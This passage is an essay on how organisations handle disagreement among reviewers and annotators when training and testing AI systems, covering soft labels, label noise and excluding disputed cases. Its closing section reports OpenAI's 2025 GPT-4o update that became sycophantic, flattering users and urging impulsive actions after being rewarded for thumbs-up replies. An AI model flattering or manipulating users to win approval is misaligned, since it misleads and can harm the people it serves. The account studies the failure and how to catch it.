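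Asking reviewers to look at a proposal again could reveal that a colleague disagreed. The organisation could disguise this by mixing in ten proposals the two reviewers had agreed on. This would require 20 more reviews, but it would also show how often reviewers change their minds even when they agreed the first time.

Reviewers' stated reasons also need checking because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. If a reviewer attributes a decision to a missing fact, supplying that fact should change the decision, and if it doesn't, the decision had another cause.

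An organisation can fix some unclear rules before labelling starts. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators tested the guidelines on about 50 examples, and the researchers fixed the gaps this exposed before five people labelled each case. The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreements came from real boundary cases, since all five annotators gave different labels only about 1% of the time. That is weak evidence, because an unclear rule usually has two plausible readings, so it would split the five annotators between two labels.

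### When to leave a case out

Leaving a disputed case out of training is sometimes the right response, particularly when the answer depends on a fact the system will never have. If an AI purchasing agent can't look up a supplier's record, training it on decisions that depended on that record would teach it to approve some requests and refuse others with no basis in the information available to it.

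*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives an example of such a procedure, though for testing an AI system rather than training one. Two annotators answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. When only one annotator gave an answer, the specialist checked it independently. The study excluded questions that both annotators declined to answer and those the specialist could not settle. It also separated disagreements that would affect a patient's care from those that would not, which helps an organisation decide which disagreements deserve the most attention.

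A model trained without disputed cases can still receive them in use, and it may answer them with full confidence. Excluding disputed cases from a test makes the system look better than it is, because the test no longer includes the hardest cases. The organisation should therefore keep a separate list of the cases it leaves out of training, so that it can check whether the system refers similar cases to a person.

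### Errors and the cost of recording them

The evidence partly supports the objection that much disagreement is plain error, and that preserving it only preserves mistakes. The eye doctors in Guan and colleagues' study disagreed with one another on 45% of photographs, and with their own earlier grades on 29%. On that rough comparison, individual doctors' inconsistency could explain about two-thirds of the disagreement. This is why the first step in the protocol is to check for slips.

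As with preference data, random slips do limited damage when there are many examples. Guan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits after replacing half of the correct labels with random wrong ones, and its error rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the error rate was 8.2%, because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits and the right one was still the most common. But the network needed a lot of data to offset the errors. Training on 60,000 labels of which 80% were wrong worked about as well as training on 1,000 correct ones, and a novel case with a single label has no other labels to offset a mistake.

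Recording reasons probably takes less time than it seems. In the tutoring project, an expert took just under three minutes on average to label a disputed remark and explain the choice. At that rate, both reviewers could explain all 20 splits in about two hours of combined work. Proposed updates are longer than tutors' remarks, so the actual time would be longer. The second review that reveals the splits takes more time than recording the reasons, and an organisation has to do that review whether or not it records them.

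### Acting while reviewers disagree

A system can't wait until everyone agrees. The purchasing agent has to pay the supplier or not, and rejecting an update is also a decision because it keeps the old behaviour in place. The organisation can record a disagreement and still act, but it has to choose what happens while the disagreement is unresolved. If the agent holds the payment and asks a person, the organisation loses some time, whereas money paid early by default may be hard to recover.

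A soft label can guide that choice when reviewers disagree about a fact. Suppose 60% of reviewers think an update is safe, 60% is a fair estimate of the chance that it is, and a bad update would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good. The expected result of approving the update is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the organisation should reject it even though most reviewers think it is safe. When reviewers disagree about values, the calculation doesn't apply because the 60% is only the share who support the update.

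OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which the company had to act on conflicting signals. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of the update's several changes rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

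Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw it three days later, and has since called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

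The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked because much of it measured the same thing, users' approval. A model trained partly to win that approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures it, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than the number of testers suggested.

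Under the protocol, "slightly off" was a split with an unknown cause. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, looked for what they had in common and built a test for it while users kept the previous version, which already worked. The company has since added tests for sycophancy. It also says it will block a launch if testers judge that a model's behaviour is a problem, even when trials with users look good.

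This is one release, which OpenAI examined because it went wrong. The account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. In Norwegian breast screening, most warnings that radiologists dismissed after discussion were false alarms, and the same may be true of testers' doubts. If OpenAI logged every such doubt, including those it overruled, it could later work out which kinds predicted trouble.
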